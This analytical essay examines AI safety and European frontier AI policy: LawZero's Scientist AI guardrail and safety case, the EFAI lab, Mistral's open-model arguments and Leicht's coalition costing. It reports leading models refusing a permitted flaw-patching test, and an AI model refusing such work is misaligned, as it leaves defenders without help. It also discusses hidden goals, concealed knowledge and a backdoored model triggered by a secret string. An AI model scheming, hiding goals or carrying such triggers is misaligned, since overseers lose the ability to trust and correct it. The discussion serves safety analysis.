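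The design of Scientist AI begins with the training data. Suppose a manufacturer claims on its website that a pesticide is harmless. An ordinary language model learns to write similar claims. Scientist AI would instead record that the manufacturer made the claim, with the source and date. It would treat "the pesticide is harmless" as a separate statement and estimate how likely it is to be true.

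It makes the estimate by approximating Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Take an invented case in which the starting probability is 50 per cent. The manufacturer would call the pesticide harmless with a probability of 95 per cent if that were true, and 90 per cent if it were false. Then

P(harmless, given the claim) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 51%.

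The manufacturer's claim hardly changes the estimate, because the manufacturer would probably have made it even if the pesticide were harmful. If an independent laboratory then finds no harm, and that result has a 90 per cent chance when the pesticide is harmless and a 20 per cent chance when it isn't, the estimate rises to 83 per cent. A single underlying fact can help explain what many sources wrote, and Bengio and colleagues expect this to push the system towards working out what is true instead of repeating what people say.

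The Predictor makes the estimates. Its training is meant to leave it with no stake in what happens, unlike a forecaster whose pay depends on umbrella sales, who has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. The training scores the Predictor only against a fixed dataset and its starting assumptions, never on the effects of its answers once people use them. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence-invariance. It rules out reinforcement learning that rewards a model for bringing about preferred outcomes, as well as less obvious feedback, such as keeping whichever version of the model turned out best after release. The Predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes a long-running scheme harder to carry out.

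For a hard question, a second component called the Explainer proposes several rough sets of intermediate statements that might be relevant to the answer. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is and averages over the sets. People can then read the statements to see what the answer is based on.

Lastly, a layer of ordinary software decides what to do with the answer. Its main safety check is a guardrail that uses the Predictor's estimate of how much an answer or action would increase the risk of a specified harm. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that tries to install a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the likely benefits, harms and uncertainty, and the software permits the installation only if the forecasts meet limits people set in advance.

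The formal version measures added risk in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If an action raises the chance of harm from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, the log-odds rise by about 2.3, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 would block the action. For rare harms, that limit allows an action to multiply the risk by at most about 2.7.

### What the safety case proves and assumes

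LawZero released its formal safety case in July 2026. It concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it would raise the log-odds of a particular harm above a set limit. They prove that, at any stage of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

To define R, they group all possible Predictors by score on the training objective. Some share of each group would be dangerous if chance alone had produced the Predictors, and R is the largest of these shares. C is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

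The proof is short, and most of the dispute will be over whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a large, deliberate harm needs many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan requires the Predictor to misjudge 20 separate actions as safe. If each error has an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance of all 20 is 10^-20. But a neural network's errors are often related. If one flaw, present in 1 per cent of Predictors, caused all 20 errors, R would be at least 1 per cent, which is too high for the guarantee to be of much use.

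They argue that C is small because nothing in the training rewards a Predictor for causing harm, so training could favour dangerous ones only by coincidence. The argument is reasonable, and the lack of such a reward is the design's main advantage over ordinary training. But the system does not yet exist in full. For instance, the paper sets out requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but no complete algorithm.

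The theorem also assumes that nobody has rigged the dataset or the starting assumptions to steer the system towards harm, and that the data contain enough information to recognise the danger in question. The second assumption is needed because the theorem measures harm by what a perfect reasoner would conclude from that data. A perfectly honest Predictor could therefore approve a disastrous action because no one had ever recorded anything like it.

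Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or inputs designed to trick the system. It also doesn't cover agents built around the Predictor, or several Predictors working together. These gaps are serious in a guardrail because attackers would try to trick it as soon as it was in use, and a successful guardrail would run in thousands of copies.

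They also discuss a problem that safety researchers call eliciting latent knowledge, which arises because a model may have knowledge that its answers don't reveal. They reply that the Explainer's statements feed directly into the prediction, so an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion lowers the system's accuracy in training. They concede that this fails for knowledge the system cannot put into words, but they think a hidden goal would still have to cause a detectable pattern of errors before it could do much damage.

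LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The case for Scientist AI will be much easier to judge once there are figures for how often the guardrail misses harmful actions and how often it blocks harmless ones.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Anyone with a good predictor can make an agent out of it. A short program could list the possible actions, ask the Predictor how likely each is to achieve some goal, and carry out the best:

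chosen action = the action a with the highest P(goal, given a).

Bengio and colleagues accept that people can use the Predictor to build an agent that pursues a goal, such as winning a contract or disabling a power grid. Some of the group want to build agents from it themselves, because they hope these would be safer. They argue that the goal would be written in ordinary code, which others can read and audit, and that each action would still have to pass the guardrail. Such an agent would be easier to control than one whose goals are hidden among billions of parameters.

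The reply works only for people who keep the guardrail. Someone who stole the Predictor could run it without one, and so could anyone if LawZero published the parameters. LawZero may find it hard to reconcile keeping its best model private with its belief that AI should be "a global public good". A public lab can share its methods, its test results and controlled access to its system without releasing the parameters, but this is less open than Apertus.

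### When safety research also raises capability

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful. LawZero wants Scientist AI to speed up scientific discovery, and a system that generates and tests hypotheses well could also speed up AI research. Even a system used only as a guardrail could have this effect, because if companies trust AI agents more, they will use them for more tasks, and the leading labs will earn more from the next model.

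Fudenberg and Koh's model helps to show when this would be a problem. In the earlier example, safety knowledge advanced at half the firms' top speed (g = 0.5), and firms could sustain restraint only if the effective risk of disaster was at least 1 − g, a cutoff of 0.5. Three cases show how a public lab could change it:

- If the lab speeds up safety knowledge by half and leaves capability alone, g rises to 0.75 and the cutoff falls to 0.25, so firms can sustain restraint at lower levels of risk.
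- If it also raises the firms' top speed by a fifth, g rises only to 0.625 and the cutoff falls to 0.375.
- If it speeds up both by half, g stays at 0.5 and nothing is gained.

By this standard, a safety method that increases capability can still be worth having, as long as it improves safety proportionally more. No one has measured either effect for Scientist AI. A guardrail probably does fairly well on this test because it mostly limits what an existing agent may do, but a Predictor that could do original science might do badly.

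Bengio and colleagues argue that the rules that make their Predictor accurate also penalize coordinated deception, so a developer wouldn't have to give up performance to get safety. If they are right, commercial labs would have a selfish reason to copy the design. But a lab that hopes to be copied for its performance can hardly promise that it won't raise capability.

### Whether the leading labs would adopt it

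The leading labs have invested heavily in AI agents, which they train partly by rewarding success at tasks. The Scientist AI design excludes that kind of reward from the Predictor's training. The labs are unlikely to adopt the whole design soon, because they would have to replace much of what they do now, without proof yet that the replacement works as well.

The guardrail is much easier to adopt, because a lab or its customers can add it to an existing agent. According to Be Giant, Scientist AI will first be used this way, checking the actions of systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini and blocking any that are too risky. *AI Safety* describes the guardrail as one of several controls, to be combined with independent verification and limits on what the agent can access.

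Customers may matter more here than the labs. A bank that runs Claude could put a guardrail between the model and its payment systems without asking Anthropic. Governments could require one in public contracts, where a state-funded lab with a reliable product would have an advantage. But such guardrails would cover only AI that outsiders use, not the unreleased models that a leading lab runs internally, which may be the most dangerous.

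Customers will also consider how much work the guardrail creates. If an agent takes 1,000 steps to finish a job and the guardrail wrongly stops 1 per cent of them, someone has to deal with 10 false alarms. People tend to switch off alarms that are so often wrong. The guardrail must also foresee the effects of actions chosen by a more capable system, and a lab far behind the frontier could struggle to train a Predictor that can do this. LawZero may therefore be able to check the agents of 2026 well but not those of 2028.

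### Europe's non-profit frontier lab

The European Frontier AI Initiative is broader than LawZero, which is small and depends on one idea, and it has more money behind it. The European Commission announced the initiative in October 2025 and launched it the next month at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin. France, Germany and the Commission wanted it to be the best-funded non-profit frontier AI initiative in the world and to build models "more aligned with our values". It would combine public and private money, and hand successful projects over to private investors once those investors were ready.

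CFG welcomed the plan for five reasons: its goal, its resources, its non-profit structure, its openness to partners outside the EU, and its urgency. It argued that a non-profit could escape the pressure to "release or perish" that commercial labs face, along with the pressure of competition between the United States and China. This is the CERN argument in its most direct form. CFG also listed five things the founders had to get right:

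- a precise mission, centred on AI that people can understand and control and that works reliably
- a way to move money, data and computing power to the best projects, using teams of mixed nationality as CERN does
- security strong enough to protect sensitive research from spies and thieves
- a leader who understands both the technology and politics, with Matt Clifford's founding leadership of the UK AI Safety Institute as a partial template
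- quick decision-making that doesn't depend on consensus among all the members.

This is sensible advice, though there is some tension between openness and security. Spies have less to steal from a lab that publishes everything, and a lab that protects its results is less useful to other developers. The handover to private investors, which CFG approves of, is a bigger worry. Unless the transfer came with conditions, it would put the lab's most successful models back under the commercial pressure the lab exists to avoid.

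The research agenda also differs from Bengio's. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists the early priorities as reinforcement learning, AI agents, AI for machines such as robots, and "world models", which learn to predict how their surroundings change. Bengio and colleagues regard reinforcement learning as one of the main sources of hidden goals. Working on these topics doesn't by itself make a lab a counterweight to the leading labs, which work on them too. But a lab can study reinforcement learning to make it safer, and researchers who had never worked on AI agents would have little to teach the companies that build them.

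The project has moved more slowly than its founders hoped. CFG expected a launch in the first quarter of 2026, but during that quarter the Commission was still inviting experts to a 23 April forum on what the Initiative should do. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, describes a lab that pools public computing capacity and private investment, with the Commission's support. EFAI appears to be the lab that the Frontier AI Initiative was planning.

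According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026), private partners have committed €800 million over five years, or about €160 million a year. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports total initial funding of more than €1 billion, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

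The countries would also provide 100 million hours of chip time a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report. This equals about 11,400 chips running all year. Mistral's Large 4 took around 5.5 million chip-hours to train, so the chip time would cover about 18 such runs a year if EFAI's chips were as good as the ones Mistral used. That is plenty for research and for testing new designs at a realistic size, but 11,400 chips is about 1 per cent of the million in Anthropic's agreement with Google.

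CFG itself warned that the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5-fold each year, and that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets could train one. At that rate, the cost would have more than doubled in the eight months between the end of March and the launch in Paris. EFAI's founders are therefore relying on new kinds of AI to make up for their lack of scale.

### What the funders want

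A public lab has to satisfy ministers rather than investors, and ministers who start by paying for safety may later ask for national success. The language around both projects gives some reason for concern about this shift.

As part of a Sovereign Technology Alliance, Canada and Germany named LawZero in their February declaration. The alliance aims to strengthen sovereign AI capacity and reduce dependence on others, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the LawZero grant an investment in "homegrown innovation" that would ensure AI is built safely and "on Canadian terms" (*Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, 2026).

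Safety is less prominent in the European case. The European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI* gives the aims of the Frontier AI Initiative as competitiveness, sovereignty and security in "trustworthy" frontier AI. President Emmanuel Macron's remarks at the close of the Paris conference where EFAI began are at odds with the idea of a counterweight. He told European leaders that they had no choice but to accelerate, and that "we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

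Supporters reply by pointing to LawZero's non-profit status, its range of funders and its governing documents. LawZero chose to be a non-profit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures", but legal form alone doesn't protect a lab from a funder that can decline to renew a grant. Having two governments and several donors helps a little more, because LawZero could survive the loss of one of them. How far its governing documents protect its mission is a separate question.

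The third reply is that sovereignty and safety overlap. A government that wants control over the AI it uses needs systems it can understand, test and correct, which is close to what CFG means by trustworthy AI. Governments that want an independent supplier may also provide money they would never give for safety alone. LawZero raised about US$35 million from donors in its first few months, and several times that from two governments once its work also counted as sovereign technology.

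This reply is fairly convincing for a guardrail, which is useful to a country only if it is reliable. It is weaker for a general-purpose lab, because a minister choosing between a safer model and a more impressive one may well choose the more impressive one. EFAI's members still have some time to prevent that. According to Paperjam's *IA*, they have yet to settle what each country will contribute, and the agreements that set those contributions could also commit them to the mission.

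## The view that many open developers are safer than a few closed ones

Some defenders of regional champions think the main danger from AI is the power that a few closed companies could gain over everyone else, and that each independent open developer reduces that danger. They care more about how many independent labs exist, and whether outsiders can run and study their models, than LawZero's supporters do, who want one carefully designed lab whose methods others copy.

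Arthur Mensch, one of the best-known people who hold this view, is chief executive of Mistral, a company that depends on open models. He told the India AI summit in February 2026 that there was "too much concentration of power in artificial intelligence", according to European Business Magazine's *What Happened at the AI Summit in Delhi?*. He did not want three or four enormous companies to own the making of AI and, through it, access to information. That same week he said the extreme risks described by other lab leaders were "still science fiction", and that AI's influence on how people think and vote was the nearer danger.

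Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, an American company whose website is the main place where developers share open models. In November he said that the chance of AI wiping out humanity was close to zero and that the real danger was building AI behind closed doors, as IT之家's *Hugging Face CEO：AI“末日风险”接近于零，真正危险来自闭门造车* (2026) reports. In an earlier interview with TIME, he described control by a few companies and open collaboration as "two different futures". *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026), from Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, found that almost everyone at the India summit also opposed control of AI by a few dominant companies, though they could not agree on what "sovereignty" means.

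They are right that the market is concentrated. France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence (2026), found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had more than 84 per cent of the world market for AI agents in May. Regulators often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. Even if the three companies split 84 per cent equally, the total would be 3 × 28² = 2,352, and American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Suppose a newcomer wins a share s by taking customers from everyone in proportion. On a scale from 0 to 1, the index changes from H to

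(1 − s)² × H + s².

If H starts at 0.235, the lowest a newcomer could bring it is about 0.19, or 1,900 on the usual scale, by taking 19 per cent of the market. By this standard, one champion could not make the market competitive however well it did, but several might.

### Economic dependence and safety

Mensch made his case most fully in "Build or surrender", an essay he posted on LinkedIn on 15 October 2026. He was replying to European leaders, including Ursula von der Leyen, who think Europe can gain more by using advanced AI than by building it. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that Europe let others build the platforms of the internet and now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. He argued that the terms could be worse with AI, because the internet runs on protocols that nobody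 owns, while the owner of a closed model sets its price, permitted uses and available versions.

In May, Mensch had given a French parliamentary inquiry a larger figure. He expected European employers to spend the equivalent of 10 per cent of their payroll on AI within three or four years, or about a trillion euros a year (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He was extrapolating from Mistral, which already spends that share. But Mistral is an AI company whose engineers no longer write their own code, so its spending is a poor guide to what a hotel or a building firm will spend.

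Even if his forecast is right, it is about economic dependence. A country can overpay for AI and have little bargaining power without anyone being in greater danger. The argument would be about safety only if a dominant supplier were likely to use its position in ways that harm people, and a champion would prevent this without adding a bigger danger of its own. A white paper from Mistral AI skips these steps when it lists surveillance, economic decline and the erosion of democratic freedoms together as results of relying on foreign technology.

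Mensch also argues that the leading labs exaggerate the dangers of AI for commercial reasons. In June 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for regulation, he accused his American rivals of "marketing de la peur" (fear marketing) and said they wanted to stop others catching up and to "solidify monopolies", according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). But a company can profit from a warning that is true, and Mensch has a commercial interest in denying this one. It is more useful to ask what the rules would cost. He told the inquiry that regulation favours large companies because they can absorb the expense, but also that Mistral's compliance team had five people in a company of about 1,000, or half a per cent of the staff. A team that size would be a heavy burden for a start-up of ten, but rules that cover only the largest models would not apply to most start-ups.

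### The power to switch a model off

Mensch's best example came on 12 June 2026, when the US government, citing national security, told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports. The programmer Simon Willison lost access to Fable just before 7 p.m. in California (Willison, 2026). The suspension lasted 18 days, according to 虎嗅网's *造，还是投降？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Mensch's essay. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) called it a wake-up call for Europe.

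A hospital that has built its work around a model could see patients harmed if it lost the model overnight, so availability is partly a safety issue. But the power to withdraw a model is also a safety measure, and open models lack it. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic disputed the need for the order, saying that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards and that other models had the same level of capability. If Anthropic was right, the order disrupted users around the world and made them little safer. This is a good reason to limit when a government can order a shutdown, but a weaker reason to prefer models that nobody can shut down.

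Supporters of champions can reply that a backup only reduces the harm from an unwise decision to use the switch, and leaves the switch itself in place. 虎嗅网 compares Mistral to Galileo, the satellite navigation system that Europe built even though America's GPS was free. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate. Galileo was late and over budget, but it gave Europe an alternative that strengthened its position in negotiations.

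The comparison works for routine tasks such as translating contracts, which a less advanced model can do. It is less convincing for cyber defence or scientific discovery, where the best model may succeed when an older one fails. 虎嗅网 thinks these are among the uses for which Europe most needs its own model. Mensch wrote in June that "we do not yet own the best language models", according to The Next Web.

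A backup also doesn't have to come from a regional champion. 虎嗅网 reports that Ecosia, a German search engine and former Mistral customer, switched to Chinese open models running on European servers and halved its costs. Mensch answers that "Dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence", because a country that only downloads models has no say in which models are released next, when, or under what licence. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral-Chef*, agrees but points out that Mistral's customers are in the same position. Mistral announced Large 4 on 6 October without naming a licence, and its customers were still waiting for the weights almost three weeks later.

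### What outsiders can check

Open developers also argue that their models are safer because outsiders can examine them. With published weights, a researcher can run the same version repeatedly, confirm that nobody has altered it, study its internal calculations, and retrain it to test how easily its safeguards can be removed. Users of a closed model must trust the developer even about which version they are using.

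But weights alone don't show what a model was trained on. Mistral does not publish its training data, and Mensch told Fortune (2025) that the company keeps some trade secrets because they are part of its value to customers. Outsiders therefore can't search the data for public test questions that may have inflated Large 4's earlier score, as they could with a fully open model such as Apertus.

A hidden instruction would be even harder to find. Suppose someone trains a model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a particular string of 20 letters. There are 26^20 possible strings, or about 2 × 10^28, which is too many to try one by one. Researchers who have the weights can look for internal traces of the trigger, but no known method is certain to find it.

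These limits are a problem for the case for champions. If inspection could show that a model was safe, a French ministry could inspect a Chinese model and would have less need of Mistral. Otherwise, its trust in Mistral has to come largely from French law and its knowledge of the company, both of which would apply to a closed French model too. A supporter could reasonably answer that having both kinds of assurance is better than having one, since inspection finds some faults and the courts can deal with a supplier that hides others. That argument favours the fully open public projects over Mistral.

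### Defenders who need their own models

AI models have become good at finding flaws in software, and both attackers and defenders use them. Defenders may not want to send their code to a foreign company. Mensch told the parliamentary inquiry that it was unthinkable for Anthropic's Mythos to scan the French army's code. With a model on its own machines, the army could search for flaws without revealing them to anyone, and no foreign order could interrupt the work. Anthropic said in a June statement that defenders used the capability in question every day. The shutdown therefore took a tool away from them as well as any attackers.

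Closed models can also be unhelpful to defenders who have access to them. Several leading ones refused to do the flaw-patching test on which Large 4 did well. A defender may be better off with a weaker model that does the work than with a stronger one that refuses, although an attacker can download the same weaker model.

The main objection is that the defender's model has to find a flaw before the attacker's does. An army with a year-old model could miss flaws that an attacker with a newer one would find. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral's models could discover all the vulnerabilities publicly credited to Mythos. But finding a flaw is much easier once someone has said which program contains it, and he did not describe how Mistral ran the comparison or how many false alarms it produced.

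But defenders have some advantages. They can read their own source code, test it before release, and run the model for as long as they can afford. Most attackers also lack unrestricted access to the newest closed models. A locally run model is therefore likely to help defenders against ordinary criminals, but less likely to help against a state with its own frontier AI.

Mensch also told the inquiry that these abilities were growing predictably and at the same time at every lab, so there was no reason to single out Mythos. This is a fair criticism of one company's publicity, but it is not reassuring, because defenders get no warning if open developers reach a hazardous capability at the same time as closed ones.

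### When more suppliers reduce risk and when they add to it

Several suppliers leave no single point of failure, as long as the danger is losing access. If each of n suppliers independently has a chance p of cutting a customer off, the customer loses everything with probability

pⁿ.

Misuse works the other way round, because an attacker needs only one supplier to make a mistake. If each has a chance q of letting a dangerous capability out, the chance that at least one does is

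1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The table sets both p and q at 10 per cent for illustration.

| Suppliers | All cut the customer off | At least one lets a dangerous capability out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The second supplier provides most of the protection against being cut off, while the risk of misuse keeps rising with each one added. In this example, two suppliers are still best for someone who thinks being cut off is five times as bad as a release, and three are best if they think it is 20 times as bad. The argument for several independent developers is therefore stronger than the argument for as many as possible.

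The disagreement is largely about how bad the two outcomes are. Delangue and Mensch give little weight to the catastrophes in the right-hand column, so they prefer more suppliers. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, does accept in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that advanced AI could help people attack computer systems or develop biological weapons, but he objects to letting a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier. He also rejects "openness at all costs" and wants a well-funded research commons instead. A commons could give researchers access to strong models without giving it to everyone, but someone would have to decide who counts as a researcher.

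Supporters of champions also reply that a new open model adds little risk if a better one is already free to download. Stronger Chinese models are available, so this probably applies to Mistral at present. But those models already protect a European customer against an American cut-off, so Mistral adds protection only for customers who can't rely on either the US or China.

### American chips and investors

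The calculation also assumes that suppliers fail independently. The three leading labs are all under US government authority, so a European customer who uses all three may in effect have one supplier. Mistral counts as a second only if the US government can't stop it too, but Mistral trains its models on Nvidia chips and gets part of its money from American investors.

Mensch asked at the inquiry whether Europe could compete without depending on foreign suppliers, and answered "évidemment non" (obviously not). He defines sovereignty as having something to bargain with. Speaking before the September funding round, he also said that venture capital funds owned less than 30 per cent of Mistral, that he would have liked European funds but there weren't any, and that the company turns down offers to buy it.

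A cutoff of American chips would take effect more slowly than the June order, which cut off Anthropic's customers within hours. If the United States stopped selling chips to Mistral, the company could keep using the ones it had, and its customers could keep running the weights they had already downloaded. The damage would come later, as Mistral fell further behind. Dependence on chips therefore weakens a champion as a future rival much more than as an emergency backup.

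Openness doesn't guarantee that many developers share power either. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Ghosh, Kaffee and colleagues, 2026) describes the open ecosystem as highly concentrated in a small percentage of models. According to Podcast Alpha (2026), Delangue says Chinese models now account for 41 per cent of downloads. Users control how they run these models, but a few companies still decide what the next generation can do.

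Some of the power that the American labs lose would go to governments. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral, unlike some competitors, claims no say over how the French army uses its products, because the army has democratic legitimacy that a company lacks. This is a serious argument against letting executives overrule elected leaders. But a company that can refuse a government is also a check on it, and the argument does not apply to the many other governments that can download the same weights.

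## The view that labs behind the frontier change little

Supporters and critics of regional champions mostly agree that these labs matter, but others think a lab well behind the frontier hardly matters. Some of these sceptics would spend the money on using foreign models instead, while Anton Leicht, a policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that a country that can't rely on foreign models needs a lab as large as the leaders'.

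### The case for using foreign models

In her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen argued for adoption, saying that Europeans "do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, call this a major shift from 2025, when the official position was that European AI was "essential to Europe's future independence". The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists the industries where it wants to apply AI, including health, transport, farming, manufacturing and defence. But the Commission still backs EFAI and the EUROPA consortium, so it has changed its emphasis without giving up on European models.

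Max Junestrand, who runs Legora, a Stockholm company that makes AI tools for lawyers, is blunter. He called a European frontier lab wishful thinking (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legora's CEO says a European frontier lab is wishful thinking*). In October he told an audience in Turin that sovereignty in software was "kind of an excuse" for companies too timid to compete globally. He accepted that sovereignty matters for energy, defence and infrastructure (Constantin, 2026, *Legora's Max Junestrand says sovereignty belongs in energy, not apps*). Defence is a large exception, since armies already use AI to choose targets and plan supplies.

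Junestrand has a commercial interest here, as Mensch does on the other side. Stanciuc points out that Junestrand's company, Legora, runs entirely on models from American labs, and that money Europe doesn't spend on a lab is available for companies like Legora. Junestrand conceded that over the past year European customers have waited longer than American ones for the newest models, and that this puts them at a disadvantage.

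*The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) gives the argument a firmer basis by describing two separate contests. In the first, the United States and China are competing for dominance, and whichever comes second will keep losing ground. In the second, other countries can get most of what they want, from logistics to factory automation, without building a frontier model. Open models have recently caught up with closed ones within three to six months, partly through distillation (training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers). Späth therefore recommends "managed dependency", in which a country chooses its suppliers carefully, spreads its risk and negotiates terms.

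He also warns that this catching up is recent and could stop. If the leading labs found a way to prevent distillation, countries that rely on open models would be stranded. The labs catching up are also mostly Chinese, while Mistral has been falling further behind.

Adoption also affects safety. A European company that buys access to Claude or GPT gives the leading labs revenue that they can spend on their next model. A large group of customers could demand safety testing in return, but it would need people able to judge the results. Nicole Lemke of the European think tank interface told Soares and Jahangir that expertise at the frontier compounds, including the ability to evaluate AI systems, and that Europe needs "enough technical depth" even if it doesn't try to win. The best safety argument for keeping a modest lab is probably that people who have trained large models are likely to be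 better at finding faults in other companies' models, even if their own never sell well.

### Leicht's $500 billion estimate

Leicht (2026) wrote *The Moonshot* in June, just after the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5. He starts from the premises that the best AI models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that America's allies can't count on being allowed to use them. If both are true, a country needs its own frontier model, whatever it costs. Leicht has argued against this conclusion before, and he invites readers to treat the essay either as a plan or as proof that the plan is absurd.

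He thinks no single middle power could pay for such a project. His likely coalition is the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would have an open invitation, but he expects them to put their security ties with Washington first. The members would own a new company, organised like an American lab, which would absorb teams from Mistral, Cohere and others. He estimates the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years.

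| Item | Cost | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion | About 3 million Blackwell-class chips, drawing 5–6 gigawatts |
| Political support | $80 billion | Cheaper electricity, and payments to affected workers and host regions |
| Staff | $65 billion | About 3,150 people, and the shares they would give up by leaving American labs |
| Temporary computing power | $25 billion | Rented chips and public supercomputers until the data centres are ready |
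| Buyouts | $25 billion | Roughly half of the coalition's existing AI sector |
| Energy | $13 billion | Running costs, grid improvements and new generation |
| Foreign AI agents | $3 billion | Coding agents for the first 18 months |

These items total $486 billion to $511 billion. The largest item is based on the computing power that one major American lab had already scheduled. Leicht reasons that the project would serve fewer customers than such a lab but might need more computing power for research. Three million chips is about 790 times the number used to train Mistral's Large 4, and about 260 times the number the EFAI countries are expected to provide. The project would also need 5 to 6 gigawatts, five or six times the capacity Mistral hopes to have by 2030.

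Leicht says his numbers might be "off by a lot" and claims only to have the right order of magnitude. At least one looks inconsistent: he budgets $10 billion for 150 senior researchers earning $5–8 million a year, but four years of their pay would total $3–5 billion. The difference is only a little over 1 per cent of the total budget. A bigger problem is that the leaders will keep advancing. A coalition that took two years to agree would have a much larger target to reach, and it would have to keep spending after it caught up. Leicht writes that having a frontier model "helps for about three months" unless the project can sell it and pay for the next one.

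The coalition would also need American chips, even though the project is meant to escape American control. Leicht proposes that if Washington blocked the chips, the coalition would withhold the Dutch firm ASML's chip-making machines and other supplies that American companies need. He calls this a highly risky bet, because it would use up much of the coalition's bargaining power. He doesn't expect any of this to happen, but he thinks that if everything went well, the project could be a few months behind the frontier within months of opening its first data centres. It could then deploy a frontier model about two years after the project's launch.

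### Why Leicht thinks a fast follower fails

A government unwilling to spend $500 billion might settle for a much cheaper fast follower. Leicht argues that this strategy fails whether or not the United States restricts access to frontier models.

If the US government restricts the best American models to itself and a few chosen buyers, labs behind the frontier can no longer study those models or train on their outputs. They also fall further behind, because the leading labs use their own unreleased coding agents to build the next generation. The trailing labs' models would then be too weak for the tasks that made countries want their own AI. If the government doesn't restrict access, countries can buy the better American models and spend the money they save on using them well.

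The argument is strong if access is either permanently open or permanently closed. So far it has been neither. The June suspension lasted 18 days, and European customers have had to wait for new models without being refused them. A follower is worth more as insurance against temporary problems of this kind. Suppose that access to frontier models is worth €100 billion a year to Europe, that Europe loses it for 18 days, and that a domestic model can do 60 per cent as much good in the meantime. The domestic model then saves

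€100 billion × 18/365 × 0.6 ≈ €3 billion,

which is as much as Mistral raised in September. But if Europeans could switch to a Chinese open model that did 50 per cent as much good, the domestic model would add only about €0.5 billion. These are invented numbers, but they show that the value of a follower depends heavily on what else is available.

Leicht accepts that labs behind the frontier have some uses. They slightly reduce the leverage of American developers, provide secure access for tasks that don't need the best model, and let companies adapt a model to data they can't share. He would encourage them through ordinary economic policy, and objects only to treating them as an answer to being locked out of frontier models.

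### What the sceptics' view means for safety

If followers are irrelevant, Mistral gives OpenAI and Anthropic no reason to hurry or hold back. This fits the 2013 race model, in which a third lab too weak to overtake the runner-up changes nothing. But the sceptics mainly discuss whether a champion is worth the money to its own country. A lab could be a bad investment for France and still take enough customers from Anthropic to worry its managers.

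A coalition that reached the frontier, however, would add another lab to the leading group. In Gan's model and most of the other race models, a new lab as strong as the leaders makes a catastrophe more likely.

The years before Leicht's project caught up could be worse. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe worry about a hostile laggard that cuts corners, and the project would fit that description better than any existing champion does. It would be a short way behind, in open conflict with the United States over chips, and dependent on governments that Leicht expects to lose enthusiasm. Its founders would also believe that a near miss was worthless, much like the teams in the 2013 model.

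Leicht gives one reason to expect less pressure. The project wouldn't need to win consumers or impress investors early on, so it could avoid making addictive products or rapidly replacing workers. Governments could use that freedom to insist on more testing, but Leicht doesn't propose this.

Leicht writes little about how the lab would handle a dangerous model. The essay's closing part asks whether "our citizens" are "still safe", but the worry there is about depending on America, not about accidents or misuse of the coalition's own AI. There is slightly more in an earlier passage on the lab's structure, where Leicht wants the lab to respond to governments on safety and national security. Each country would appoint a "project czar" with a team modelled on the British taskforce that became the first AI safety institute. The czars would tell the lab when it was about to cross a government's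 red lines, but they would also have to believe in the project and warn governments that came too close to slowing it down.

The budget has no line for safety research or testing either. One per cent of it would be $5 billion, more than 20 times what Canada and Germany have promised LawZero. Leicht isn't opposed to all restraint. The outline of an interview in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* says that pausing AI development wouldn't work but a coordinated slowdown might. He doesn't discuss whether a coalition that had just spent $500 billion to catch up would agree to slow down.

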